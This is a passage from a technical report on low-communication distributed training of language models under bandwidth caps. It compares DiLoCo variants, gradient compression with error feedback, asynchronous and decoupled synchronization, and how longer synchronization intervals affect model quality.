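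| Link cap | Utilization when synchronizing at every step | Shortest interval for full utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 40% | 3 steps |
| 25 Gbit/s | 10% | 10 steps |
| 10 Gbit/s | 4% | 25 steps |
| 1 Gbit/s | 0.4% | 250 steps |
| 0.1 Gbit/s | 0.04% | 2,500 steps |

Both columns assume full overlap, so the intervals are lower limits. With many sites they would be up to twice as long.

Under a tighter cap, the developer can keep the chips busy by choosing a longer interval between synchronizations, but this reduces the model's quality. A shorter interval would leave the chips waiting for part of the time. At 1 Gbit/s, synchronizing every 125 steps instead of every 250 would halve utilization, which would be worthwhile only if the longer interval harmed the model at least as much as losing half the compute.

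Full overlap becomes harder as the interval H grows. If the link is always busy, sending each fragment takes H steps divided by the number of fragments. With the 100-billion-parameter model's 36 fragments, this is just under three steps at H = 100 but more than eight at H = 300, beyond the recommended five. The developer then has to accept staler updates, use smaller fragments or leave the chips idle while they wait for data. On the very slow links that *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* targets, a five-step overlap barely raised utilization, presumably because the exchanges took far longer than five steps.

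Larger runs need longer intervals between exchanges under the same bandwidth cap. With each link capped at 1 Tbit/s, Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design would take 63 years if it exchanged updates at every step, and would need an interval of about 230 steps to finish in 100 days. At 25 Gbit/s, the interval would have to be about 9,200 steps, or 12 hours of training. The longest interval in the 2023 DiLoCo experiments was 2,000 steps, on a model with 150 million parameters.

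## Compressing what is sent, and where compression begins to damage the model

A developer can make each exchange smaller instead of waiting longer between exchanges. Quantization sends every entry of the outer gradient but uses fewer than the usual 16 bits for each. Sparsification sends only some of the entries, usually the largest, and treats the rest as zero.

### A four-number example

Suppose a site's outer gradient has four entries: 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. At 16 bits each, the message is 64 bits long.

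Two bits can represent only four values. If the sites agree on −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, the site rounds each entry to the nearest of these and sends 0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The message shrinks to 8 bits, but the last entry is now three times its original size. Rounding distorts small entries most, relative to their size, because the four values must be spread widely enough to cover the large ones.

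Top-k sparsification sends the k entries with the largest absolute values. With k = 1, the site sends 0.9 and its position in the list, which takes 18 bits. The receiver treats the other three entries as zero.

These errors do lasting harm if they repeat. If the outer gradient stayed the same every round, the last entry would always arrive too large, or the second would never arrive at all. Error feedback prevents this. Each site stores whatever compression left out and adds it to the next outer gradient before compressing again:

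$$A_t = \lambda R_{t-1} + \Delta_t, \qquad S_t = C(A_t), \qquad R_t = A_t - S_t$$

Here Δ is the site's outer gradient, C the compression, S the message it sends and R the stored remainder. The factor λ, at or slightly below 1, makes old remainders fade. With λ = 1 and two-bit rounding, this is what happens to the last entry over three rounds:

| Round | Entry plus remainder | Sent | New remainder |
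|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The messages add up to 0.3, which is three times 0.1. With top-1 sparsification, the site sends 0.9 in each of the first two rounds, while the remainder for the second entry grows to −0.8. In the third round that entry reaches −1.2 and becomes the largest in magnitude, so the site sends all three rounds of its change at once.

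### Plain rounding works down to four bits

The clearest test of low-bit rounding is in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Google researchers trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens, under simulated hardware failures, and varied only the number of bits per entry:

| Bits per entry | Change in evaluation loss | Average text score | Average vision score |
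|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | baseline | 55.4 | 36.6 |
| 4 | +0.09% | 55.3 | 34.4 |
| 2 | +32% | 42.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | +83% | 37.3 | 0.0 |

Four bits would raise a model's loss of 2.5 by about 0.002, and two bits would raise it by about 0.8. The lower vision score at four bits is probably noise. About half of the drop comes from one benchmark, MMMU, on which similar 2-billion-parameter runs in the same paper scored between 12 and 22.

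Four-bit entries therefore cut traffic to a quarter with almost no damage to the model, at least at this size. A developer can use that reduction for more frequent exchanges. For two sites training the 405-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gbit/s link, the shortest interval that keeps the chips busy falls from 250 steps to 63.

The paper describes no error feedback in this test and suggests more advanced compression as a next step. The collapse at two bits therefore shows the limit of this kind of rounding and may not apply to other compression methods.

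### Going lower with error feedback

Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combined top-k sparsification, two-bit values and error feedback in a method called SparseLoCo. It divides each weight matrix into blocks of 4,096 entries and sends the largest few from every block. These are their results for a model with 512 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens by eight replicas:

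| Method | Share of entries sent | Message size | Number of exchanges | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, 16 bits | 100% | 8.2 Gbit | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, H = 15, 8 bits | 100% | 4.1 Gbit | 163 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 2 bits | 3.12% | 0.14 Gbit | 163 | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 2 bits | 0.78% | 0.04 Gbit | 163 | 2.79 |

When SparseLoCo sends 3.12% of the values, its messages are 30 times smaller than DiLoCo's 8-bit ones and 60 times smaller than 16-bit ones. Each two-bit value needs another 6.6 bits to identify its place in the block, so the positions take up three quarters of the message.

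The loss of 2.70 is almost as low as in ordinary training, and lower than DiLoCo's. Results were similar for larger and different models. With 2 billion parameters, 16 replicas and H = 50, SparseLoCo reached 2.36, compared with 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for data-parallel training. On a small mixture of experts, SparseLoCo reached 2.741, compared with 2.803 for DiLoCo and 2.739 for data-parallel training. *Covenant-72B* (2026) also used SparseLoCo to train its 72-billion-parameter model, but had no matching single-site run for comparison.

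Error feedback probably explains most of the difference from the 32% increase in the Google test. In a separate experiment, Sarfi and colleagues rounded all entries to two bits, without sparsification, and used error feedback with plain averaging. The loss curve closely followed the one at full precision. The Google test also differed in other ways, including the model, the rounding scheme and the simulated failures, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of error feedback.

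One bit was too few even for SparseLoCo, whose loss rose from 2.70 to 4.79. Other one-bit methods may do better. *Sign compression for Muon* (2026) reviews methods that send only the sign of each entry and correct the resulting bias with error feedback, momentum or added randomness.

### Why the outer momentum has to go

When Sarfi and colleagues sparsified DiLoCo's updates by sending only the largest entries and left the rest of the method unchanged, the loss rose sharply as they sent fewer entries, with or without error feedback. They suspect that the outer momentum is the cause. In the example above, the second entry arrives as −1.2 because it carries three rounds of change. Momentum would then repeat most of that update in each of the next two rounds, although the site had already sent the full amount.

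SparseLoCo therefore replaces the outer momentum with the stored remainders, which also add up changes from earlier rounds. To check this explanation, Sarfi and colleagues gave each DiLoCo replica its own momentum and deleted the largest 25% of its entries after every round, much as sending entries removes them from the remainder. The loss was 2.761, compared with 2.760 for normal DiLoCo and 2.868 without any outer momentum. Error feedback also needs no extra memory, because the remainders take the place of the momentum.

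In *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept the outer momentum but changed the inner optimizer from AdamW to Muon, which adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that no single direction dominates it. The replicas' outer gradients then agreed more closely with the update a single replica would have made. In compression tests on a 416-million-parameter model with eight replicas and H = 30, they rounded entries to eight, four and two bits, with and without error feedback.

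MuLoCo reached a lower loss than DiLoCo under compression. However, Muon also beat AdamW in ordinary data-parallel training, with a loss of 2.642 against 2.686. Some of MuLoCo's advantage therefore comes from its optimizer, Muon, which a single-site developer could also use.

### Compressed messages need a different exchange

In a ring all-reduce, each site adds its own numbers to those it receives and passes the sum on. If the sites send low-bit numbers, each one has to expand them, add its own and round the sum again, so errors build up around the ring. Thérien and colleagues avoided this by having every site send each piece of its data directly to the site responsible for adding up that piece. The traffic is the same as in a ring, but the numbers are rounded only twice.

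Sparse messages are harder to combine because each site chooses different entries. The usual solution is an all-gather, in which each of the M sites receives the messages of the other M − 1. In a ring all-reduce, by contrast, a site's traffic never exceeds twice the size of the gradient. When SparseLoCo sends 3.12% of entries, it therefore needs 60 times less traffic than a 16-bit ring for two sites, but only 15 times less for eight and 6 times less for 20. Beyond about 30 sites, it would need more traffic than simple four-bit rounding. Sarfi and colleagues point out that sites could reduce this traffic by adding up overlapping entries along the way.

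### Exchanging with one partner

Some methods save communication by giving up the full average. In Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues' *NoLoCo* (2025), each replica exchanges data with one randomly chosen partner per round. For replica i with partner j, the outer step is

$$v_i \leftarrow \beta v_i - \eta\,\frac{\Delta_i+\Delta_j}{2} - \gamma\,\frac{W_i-W_j}{2}, \qquad W_i \leftarrow W_i + v_i$$

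where W is the replica's parameters at the start of the round and v its momentum. The last term, with strength γ, pulls the partners toward each other. Because partners change every round, information eventually reaches all replicas. With only two sites, the pair is the whole group and the method reduces to DiLoCo.

Kolehmainen and colleagues measured the average time per inner step for a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 32 chips, each with its own replica in the DiLoCo and NoLoCo runs, at H = 100:

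| Method | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully sharded data-parallel | 5,368 s | 549 s | 41 s |
| DiLoCo | 61.8 s | 6.55 s | 1.70 s |
| NoLoCo | 15.3 s | 2.80 s | 1.64 s |

(The paper also lists throughputs 100 times higher than these times imply, but a 100 Mbit/s link could not carry the model that fast.)

NoLoCo's fourfold advantage at 100 Mbit/s would probably shrink with a better all-reduce. Judging by the table, each DiLoCo exchange took about eight minutes at 1 Gbit/s. A ring all-reduce of a model this size should take less than two minutes, even with 32-bit numbers. The paper's analysis assumes a tree-shaped all-reduce, which takes longer as the number of replicas grows.

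NoLoCo compares well with DiLoCo on model quality. For the largest model, with 6.8 billion parameters and 16 replicas, perplexity on web text was 16.6 for NoLoCo, 17.3 for DiLoCo and 15.7 for ordinary training. But NoLoCo exchanged updates twice as often as DiLoCo in these runs, every 50 steps instead of every 100. If it had also exchanged updates every 50 steps in the speed test, its advantage at 100 Mbit/s would have been about twofold.

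*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* still averages parameters across all replicas, but does so in the background. After an outer step, each replica immediately starts training from its own parameters while the averaging runs over the network. At the end of the round, the replica applies its new outer update to that average. The averaging can take a whole round without making any update stale, although the replicas start each round from slightly different parameters. An optional exchange between pairs of replicas brings their parameters closer together, but the chips must wait for it.

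The following results are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens by eight replicas. All methods except data-parallel use H = 100. The utilization figures come from a simulation.

| Method | Perplexity | Utilization at 100 Mbit/s | Utilization at 200 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 14.85 | 1% | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 15.52 | 36% | 53% |
| Pairs only, similar to NoLoCo | 15.83 | 49% | 66% |
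| Background average only | 15.91 | 56% | 100% |
| Background average and pairs | 15.60 | 36% | 66% |

Compared with DiLoCo at 200 Mbit/s, averaging in the background nearly doubles utilization and raises the loss by only 0.025. Training on a trillion tokens would take 16 weeks instead of 29. But the gap in loss grows with more replicas. After 10 billion tokens, it was 0.04 with eight replicas and 0.07 with 16.

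### Do the savings multiply?

On paper, the savings from longer intervals, fewer bits and fewer entries multiply. For two sites whose exchanges run entirely behind computation, the link speed needed is

$$B = \frac{N \cdot d \cdot b}{H \cdot S}$$

where d is the share of entries sent, b the bits per entry sent (including its position) and S again the step time. At an interval of 100 steps, four-bit entries reduce the 405-billion-parameter model's requirement from 2.5 to 0.62 Gbit/s. With SparseLoCo's 3.12% of entries instead, 42 Mbit/s would be enough, nearly 6,000 times less than the 249 Gbit/s for 16-bit exchanges at every step.

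That last figure assumes that 3.12% is still enough at H = 100, although the good result came from H = 15. Sarfi and colleagues tested several intervals with the 512-million-parameter model and eight replicas. The table shows the smallest share of entries at which SparseLoCo did at least as well as DiLoCo with the same interval:

| Interval | DiLoCo loss | Share of entries needed | SparseLoCo loss | Share sent per inner step |
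|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.76 | 1.56% | 2.74 | 0.10% |
| 50 | 2.81 | 6.25% | 2.79 | 0.13% |
| 100 | 2.87 | 12.5% | 2.85 | 0.13% |
| 250 (twice the tokens) | 2.77 | 25% | 2.74 | 0.10% |

The share needed grew almost in proportion to the interval, so the number of entries sent per inner step hardly changed. Positions take fewer bits when the entries are closer together, but a 17-fold longer interval still only about halved the traffic. At H = 100, sending 3.12% gave a loss of 2.96, which is 0.09 higher than DiLoCo's. If 12.5% were sent, the 405-billion-parameter model would need about 125 Mbit/s, three times what simple multiplication gives.

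Short test runs may exaggerate this conflict. At H = 100, the whole run had only 24 exchanges, so a replica sending 3.12% each time could share updates for at most 75% of its parameters. A frontier run with a million steps would have 10,000 exchanges, so the stored remainders would have far more chances to be sent. It is unknown whether a smaller share would then be enough, because the largest model in these controlled comparisons had 2 billion parameters.

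Other combinations have better support. Sarfi and colleagues added Streaming DiLoCo's staggered exchanges to SparseLoCo in a 1-billion-parameter model, which cut peak traffic to a third and left the loss at 2.51. The four-bit Google run also used staggered exchanges, with a two-step overlap. NoLoCo and *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* leave compression to future work. Their replicas exchange parameters as well as outer gradients, and rounding parameters to a few bits could disturb the model much more than rounding outer gradients, which are small changes to the parameters.

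## Letting sites continue without waiting for each other

DiLoCo and most of its variants need every site to take part in every exchange, however rarely the exchanges happen. A round therefore lasts until the slowest site has finished its H inner steps and the slowest link has carried its data:

$$T_{\text{round}} = H\cdot\max_i S_i + E\!\left(\min_i B_i\right)$$

S<sub>i</sub> is the step time of site i, B<sub>i</sub> is its link speed, and E is the exchange time at the speed in brackets.

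Suppose seven sites need 26 seconds per step and an eighth needs 31. If all eight process equal shares of the batch, the seven faster sites are idle 16% of the time. Adding the eighth site slows the run, because finishing eight shares every 31 seconds is slower than finishing seven every 26 seconds.

Slow participants, called stragglers, are common even inside one cluster. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) found that they slowed 42.5% of the training jobs traced on a real cluster and wasted 10.4% of allocated chip time. In the jobs that took more than three times as long as they should have, fewer than 3% of the workers caused the problem, mostly through slow computation rather than slow communication, so a faster link would not have helped much.

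### Asynchronous updates and staleness

In asynchronous local SGD, a server holds the shared parameters. When a site finishes its inner steps, it sends its outer gradient to the server, which applies it immediately and returns the latest parameters. The site then starts its next round without waiting for the others.

The disadvantage is staleness. While a slow site works through its round, the server keeps changing the parameters that the site started from. Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *HeLoCo*, define the staleness of an update as

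$$\tau = t - s$$

where s is the server's outer step count when the site received its parameters, and t is the count when its update arrives. If one site needs an hour per round and another needs three and a half, the server has already applied three updates from the fast site when the slow site's first one arrives, so τ = 3.

In one of Al Asif and colleagues' experiments, five workers took between 0.74 and 7.5 seconds per step. The fastest supplied 58.2% of all updates, with an average staleness of 0.72. The two slowest together supplied 12%, with average staleness of 14.4 and 16.5. The model therefore learned mostly from the fast workers, which is a problem if the workers hold different data.

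Kale, Douillard and Donchev (2025), in *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo*, measured the damage from staleness without any difference in speed. They trained a 500-million-parameter model on two replicas and deliberately delayed the outer gradients. The evaluation loss rose from 2.67 with a delay of one inner step to 3.01 with a delay of a whole interval.

With two replicas, most of that damage is avoidable if each replica uses its own newest outer gradient. A model with a billion parameters trained this way reached 2.69, compared with 2.66 for a one-step delay. But only one of the M contributions to each update is fresh, so with 20 sites, 95% of each update would still be old. *LACCO* avoids staleness by keeping two sets of parameters and training one while the outer gradient for the other is in transit. Its replicas still have to stay synchronized, so it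 hides slow transfers but doesn't help with slow or broken sites.

### Why applying updates one at a time failed

Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of asynchronous DiLoCo in *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling*. They continued training a 20-million-parameter model with four workers, each taking 50 inner steps per round. Ordinary DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 41.35, while the asynchronous version reached 44.27, a loss about 0.07 higher.

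Differences in speed were not the main cause, because the result was also 44.27 when all four workers were equally fast. The trouble was the outer momentum. Suppose four workers return the same outer gradient g at the same moment, the momentum starts at zero, and β = 0.9. DiLoCo averages the four and moves the parameters by (1 + β)g = 1.9g, times the outer learning rate. A server that applies them one after another builds up momentum between them and moves the parameters by

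$$(1.9 + 2.71 + 3.44 + 4.10)\,g \approx 12.1\,g$$

which is more than six times as far. A lower learning rate would not fix this, because the momentum from earlier rounds also fades too fast. It shrinks by a factor of 0.9 four times per round instead of once, to 66% of its size.

Liu and colleagues tried several existing remedies. Giving stale updates less weight helped only slightly, and discarding the stalest ones did little more. Collecting updates in a buffer before applying them closed much of the gap but made early training unstable. Two changes together repaired the method:

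- **Delayed Nesterov.** The server applies each outer gradient immediately, divided by N and without momentum, and updates the momentum only after every N arrivals. In the example with N = 4, the four plain steps add up to g and the momentum adds 0.9g, which gives the same 1.9g as DiLoCo.
- **Dynamic local updates.** A worker that is half as fast takes half as many inner steps per round, so the workers finish at about the same time.

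With both changes, perplexity was between 41.09 and 41.27 at every level of speed difference, slightly better than DiLoCo's. At 150 million parameters, the two methods had almost equal perplexity, at 17.26 and 17.23.

The repair seems to hold up less well over slow links. Kim, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HALoS*, simulated 16 workers in four regions, with links of 0.12 to 0.94 Gbit/s between regions and worker speeds that differed up to eightfold. These are the results for training a model with 410 million parameters to the same loss:

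| Method | Training time (DiLoCo = 1) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 1 | 12.3 billion |
| DiLoCo with dynamic local updates | 0.52 | 10.8 billion |
| Asynchronous local SGD, repaired | 0.28 | 16.1 billion |
| HALoS | 0.13 | 11.8 billion |

Asynchronous training was more than three times as fast as DiLoCo, but it needed 31% more tokens, and therefore 31% more useful computation, to produce an equally good model. Giving slow workers fewer steps cut DiLoCo's training time by nearly half without any asynchrony. HALoS puts a server in each region that keeps combining updates from nearby workers while exchanging data with a global server. A developer with one synchronized replica per site already gets part of the benefit of this design.

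### How Decoupled DiLoCo combines updates

*Decoupled DiLoCo* is a Google DeepMind method from April 2026 that lets sites run independently but still combines their updates in groups. It divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one per step, so each fragment comes up every 24 steps. As *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes it, the procedure has six parts:

1. **Independent training.** Each replica, or "learner", takes inner steps on its own data without stopping. After every step it sends a short status message to a central synchronizer, a program that runs on ordinary processors.
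2. **Minimum quorum.** When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits until at least K of the M replicas have reported. Most of the experiments used K = 1.
3. **Grace window.** If there is time to spare, the synchronizer waits a little longer so that more replicas can join.
4. **Weighting.** The synchronizer collects the fragment from the replicas that reported and gives each a weight based on its tokens and steps.
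5. **Outer step.** It combines the outer gradients and applies Nesterov momentum once for the whole group.
6. **Return.** It sends the new fragment to the replicas, which overwrite their own version and carry on.

The grace window uses time that would otherwise go to waste. An exchange may take two steps in total without holding anyone up, so the slack is

$$\text{slack} = 2\,S - (\text{time to reach quorum} + \text{time to synchronize})$$

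With a step time of 5 seconds, a quorum after 1 second and a transfer time of 3 seconds, the slack is 6 seconds. The synchronizer waits for only part of that slack, at most one step (5 seconds).

A replica's weight is the number of tokens it has processed since the last exchange multiplied by its tokens per step, both in millions. A replica that processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps gets a weight of 24 × 1 = 24. One that completed only 12 steps of the same size gets 12 × 1 = 12. A replica that took all 24 steps with half its chips missing also processed 12 million tokens, but it gets only 12 × 0.5 = 6 because smaller batches give noisier gradients.

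Outer gradients from different replicas are nearly perpendicular, so a plain average of eight is only about 35% as long as each one. For most of the model, the synchronizer therefore averages their lengths and directions separately, which keeps the size of the outer step steady when replicas join or leave.

A replica that misses a few steps catches up through the normal exchanges. After a longer failure, it copies the parameters and optimizer state from a healthy replica while the others continue training.

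### A test on unequal chips

The clearest evidence for the grace window comes from a run on eight replicas with two generations of Google's chips, TPU v6e and TPU v5p. The slowest replicas were 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of artificial variation in speed. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens:

| | Wait for all eight | Quorum of one | Quorum of one with grace window |
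|---|---|---|---|
| Useful time | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Average text score | 54.4 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
| Average vision score | 37.6 | 25.7 | 37.0 |

Useful time, or goodput, is the share of available chip time spent on useful training steps. Without the grace window, the synchronizer usually combined one replica at a time, much like the server in Liu and colleagues' first experiments, and the model was clearly worse. A short grace window restored the scores without losing any chip time.

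However, the possible gain is limited. Going from 84% to 100% makes the run 19% faster, and a synchronous run could probably have achieved part of that speedup by giving the slower chips less work.

### Bandwidth compared with data-parallel training

The same researchers simulated the link speed that a 5-billion-parameter model needs to keep its chips computing 95% of the time. The results are in Gbit/s:

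| Step time | Datacenters | Data-parallel | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 | 113 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 5 s | 2 | 23 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 1 s | 8 | 198 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| 5 s | 8 | 40 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the work, compares 198 Gbit/s with 0.84 Gbit/s, a 236-fold saving. A factor of four comes from using 4-bit numbers, which hardly affected quality in the compression tests. The rest comes from exchanging each fragment only occasionally. Streaming DiLoCo saves bandwidth in the same way, without asynchrony.

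The simulated figures for Decoupled DiLoCo look somewhat too low for the settings used in training. At 16 bits each, 5 billion parameters take up 80 Gbit. Sending them once every 24 steps, with one-second steps and 95% utilization, requires an average of 3.2 Gbit/s between two sites, compared with the simulated 1.9 Gbit/s. The simulation may have used a longer interval or allowed two fragments in transit to use the full link at once. For planning, 3.2 Gbit/s is the safer figure, which is still 35 times less than data-parallel training needs.

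A bandwidth cap also has to leave room for replicas to recover. A returning replica must receive the parameters and optimizer state, which together are about three times the model's size, within one interval to avoid making the other replicas wait. For the 405-billion-parameter model with H = 100 and 26-second steps, this takes about 7.5 Gbit/s at 16 bits per number, on top of the 2.5 Gbit/s for normal exchanges. A 5 Gbit/s cap would therefore be enough for ordinary training, but the other replicas would have to wait during a recovery.

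### Gains from surviving hardware failures

The largest advantage reported for Decoupled DiLoCo comes from how it handles chip failures and has little to do with links. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, that means a failure every 26 seconds. The baseline was "elastic" data-parallel training, which pauses all the chips for tens of seconds after a failure, then continues without the group containing the broken one. With eight decoupled replicas, only the affected replica pauses.

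| Useful time | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Data-parallel, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 98% | 88% | 80% |

Douillard compares 88% with 27%, but the elastic baseline is the fairer one. Against it, Decoupled DiLoCo gets about 1.5 times as much useful time from 1.2 million chips. Model quality hardly suffered. After a trillion tokens with failures at that rate, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text and 58.6 on vision, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for elastic training. (The runs used thousands of real chips and replayed the failures of a much larger cluster.)

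This gain comes from reliability, not from saved bandwidth. The failure simulation's inputs are the number of chips, their failure rate, their speed differences, and repair and reconfiguration times. Link speed is not an input, so eight replicas on a single campus would gain just as much. For a developer choosing between one site and several, the 30 percentage points therefore don't offset the losses from a slow link, unless something prevents the single-site run from using the same method.

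### When asynchrony helps under a link cap

Asynchrony barely helps if a cap slows every link equally and the sites have similar chips. The sites finish their rounds together and have the same amount of data to send, so the shortest interval that keeps the chips busy stays the same. Applying the updates separately only makes them stale, as in Liu and colleagues' test with equal workers. Their repaired version avoids this problem because it is identical to DiLoCo when the workers are equal.

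Developers can also handle predictable differences between sites without asynchrony. They can give a site with older chips fewer steps or a smaller share of the batch, and they can send shorter messages over a slower link.

The case for asynchrony is strongest when delays are irregular, for example because a link carries other traffic, a site loses power or chips are available only at night. Google's researchers tested part-time availability by adding replicas to a base of four for part of a run, while holding total computation constant. Adding one replica cut the simulated training time by 10% with Decoupled DiLoCo but lengthened it by 7% with data-parallel training, which had to stop and send the model to the new replica. When links fail briefly, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* uses partial averaging so that sites don't have to abort and restart a whole exchange.

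Even then, a tight cap weakens the method, because a slower exchange leaves less time for the grace window. When the 405-billion-parameter model is split into 24 fragments, each is about 270 Gbit. At 25 Gbit/s, sending one takes 11 of the 52 seconds that two steps allow, leaving plenty of time to wait for a late site. At 5 Gbit/s it takes 54 seconds, which leaves no time to wait, so the synchronizer has to use whichever updates arrive first. The developer can recover time for the window by using 4-bit numbers, which cut the transfer to 13.5 seconds, or by using smaller fragments and a longer interval between exchanges.

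## How model quality changes when sites synchronize less often

With or without asynchrony, a tight bandwidth cap forces developers to either leave chips idle or synchronize less often. Synchronizing less often harms the model because each replica trains on different text between exchanges. The replicas' weights drift apart, and averaging them gives a worse update than frequent synchronization would.

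### Why distant replicas average badly

In a model with two parameters, x and y, the loss might be lowest along the curve y = x². If two replicas reach this curve at (−1, 1) and (1, 1), their average is (0, 1), which misses the curve by 1 in the y direction. If they had stopped at (−0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.25), their average would have missed it by only 0.25. Halving the distance between the replicas cuts the error to a quarter, so averaging does almost no harm after a little drift but much more after a lot.

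The sites could avoid drift by keeping their parameters fixed for H steps and adding up gradients, but they would then make one update per exchange instead of H. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) gives this as the intuitive reason why local steps can work better than one very large batch.

How far the replicas drift depends on the interval, the learning rate and the data. *Decentralized Gradient Tracking with Local Steps* (2023) derives an upper bound for a method based on plain gradient descent. Averaged over the steps of an interval, the part of the squared drift that comes from random sampling is at most

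$$3\,H\,\alpha^2\sigma^2$$

where α is the inner learning rate and σ² measures how much gradients vary from one batch to the next. Doubling the interval doubles this term, and halving the learning rate cuts it to a quarter. AdamW takes different steps from plain gradient descent, so for language models the formula is only a guide.

Developers normally lower the learning rate during a run, so replicas can work alone for longer toward the end. One existing rule sets H in proportion to 1/α², which keeps the term above constant. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLoCo*, adjust the interval using measurements from the run itself. One of them is how well the replicas agree:

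$$C = \frac{M\,\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2}$$

Here Δ<sub>i</sub> is the outer gradient of replica i and Δ̄ is the average over all M replicas. C equals M if the outer gradients are identical, 1 if they are perpendicular and of equal length, and 0 if they cancel. Adjusting the interval avoided 27% of the exchanges without raising the training loss. This helps less under a link cap, because a developer can't use bandwidth left unused late in the run to synchronize more often at the start.

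Differences in data also make replicas diverge, which *GradSkip* (2022) calls client drift. These differences barely affected perplexity in the original DiLoCo experiments. Douillard and colleagues reached 15.02 when they gave each of eight replicas text on different topics and 15.08 when they divided the text at random. A developer who controls every site can shuffle the data anyway, which leaves random sampling as the main cause of drift.

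The same experiments help explain why training still works when replicas go hundreds of steps without synchronizing. Replicas end up farther apart after a longer interval, but their outer gradients pointed in more similar directions at H = 1,000 than at H = 250. Over many steps, random movements partly cancel, while movement in the direction that all replicas share adds up.

Better averaging can recover some of the lost quality. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues found in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) that a few directions dominate the averaged outer gradient. Evening out the strength of all directions lowered the loss of a 178-million-parameter model with eight replicas from 2.950 to 2.889 at H = 30. The 0.061 improvement shrank to 0.017 at H = 240, so the method does little for developers who need long intervals. It also lowered the loss by 0.027 with a single replica,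 so single-site developers can get part of the gain too.

Drift may be only part of the problem. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) identifies the inner optimizer as the source of the damage from adding replicas. Each replica has to estimate the optimizer's running averages from its own small share of the batch, and synchronizing more often would not enlarge that share.

### Measured effects of the interval

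Douillard and colleagues tested synchronization intervals from 50 to 2,000 steps on a 150-million-parameter model with eight replicas. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 cut communication by a factor of 20 and raised perplexity by 2.9%, or 0.029 in loss. Their main DiLoCo run synchronized every 500 steps and reached a perplexity of 15.02. Data-parallel training with the same compute and number of steps, but batches eight times the normal size, reached 15.30. With normal batches and eight times as many steps, the same compute gave 14.72, which is 0.02 lower in loss than DiLoCo.

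Charles and colleagues ran the broadest test, with synchronization intervals (H) of 1, 5, 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps and several model sizes and numbers of replicas. H = 1 gave the worst results. From H = 5 upward, the loss rose slowly with the interval, and less for larger models. DiLoCo at H = 1 differs from ordinary data-parallel training because it applies outer momentum on top of AdamW at every step, so its poor result is not evidence against the ordinary method. Tuning may also have contributed to that result, because Charles and colleagues retuned the outer learning rate for each interval but kept the inner learning rate and batch size that were best at H = 30.

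*LACCO* reports a similar pattern for a 134-million-parameter model with four replicas and fixed settings. DiLoCo's loss was 3.034 at H = 5, about 2.96 for H between 10 and 30, and 3.016 at H = 75.

Horoi and colleagues retuned DiLoCo for each synchronization interval, so their results best isolate the interval's effect on model quality. Data-parallel training of the same 178-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.881.

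| Interval | DiLoCo loss | Penalty against data-parallel | Exchanges in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.950 | 0.069 | about 226 |
| 60 | 2.957 | 0.076 | about 113 |
| 120 | 2.976 | 0.095 | about 57 |
| 240 | 3.008 | 0.127 | about 28 |

Each doubling of the interval from H = 30 to H = 240 increased the penalty by more than the one before (0.007, 0.019 and 0.032). But more than half of the penalty at H = 240 was already present at H = 30, so for this model, splitting the run among eight replicas reduced quality more than making the interval eight times longer.

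Single small runs are noisy, so loss differences of a few hundredths may not be meaningful. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), lengthening the synchronization interval from 128 to 512 steps raised a small model's loss by 0.03 with two replicas and by 0.08 with four. With four replicas, DiLoCo outperformed data-parallel training at the 128-step interval.

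### Do larger models tolerate longer intervals?

Charles and colleagues conclude that developers can synchronize large models quite infrequently. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports the opposite trend. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps hardly affected a model with 160 million parameters but made models with 600 million and 1.5 billion noticeably worse. With the version that averages in the background, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose from 19.42 at H = 100 to 23.17 at H = 500. The corresponding increase in loss was 0.18, far more than in the other tests.

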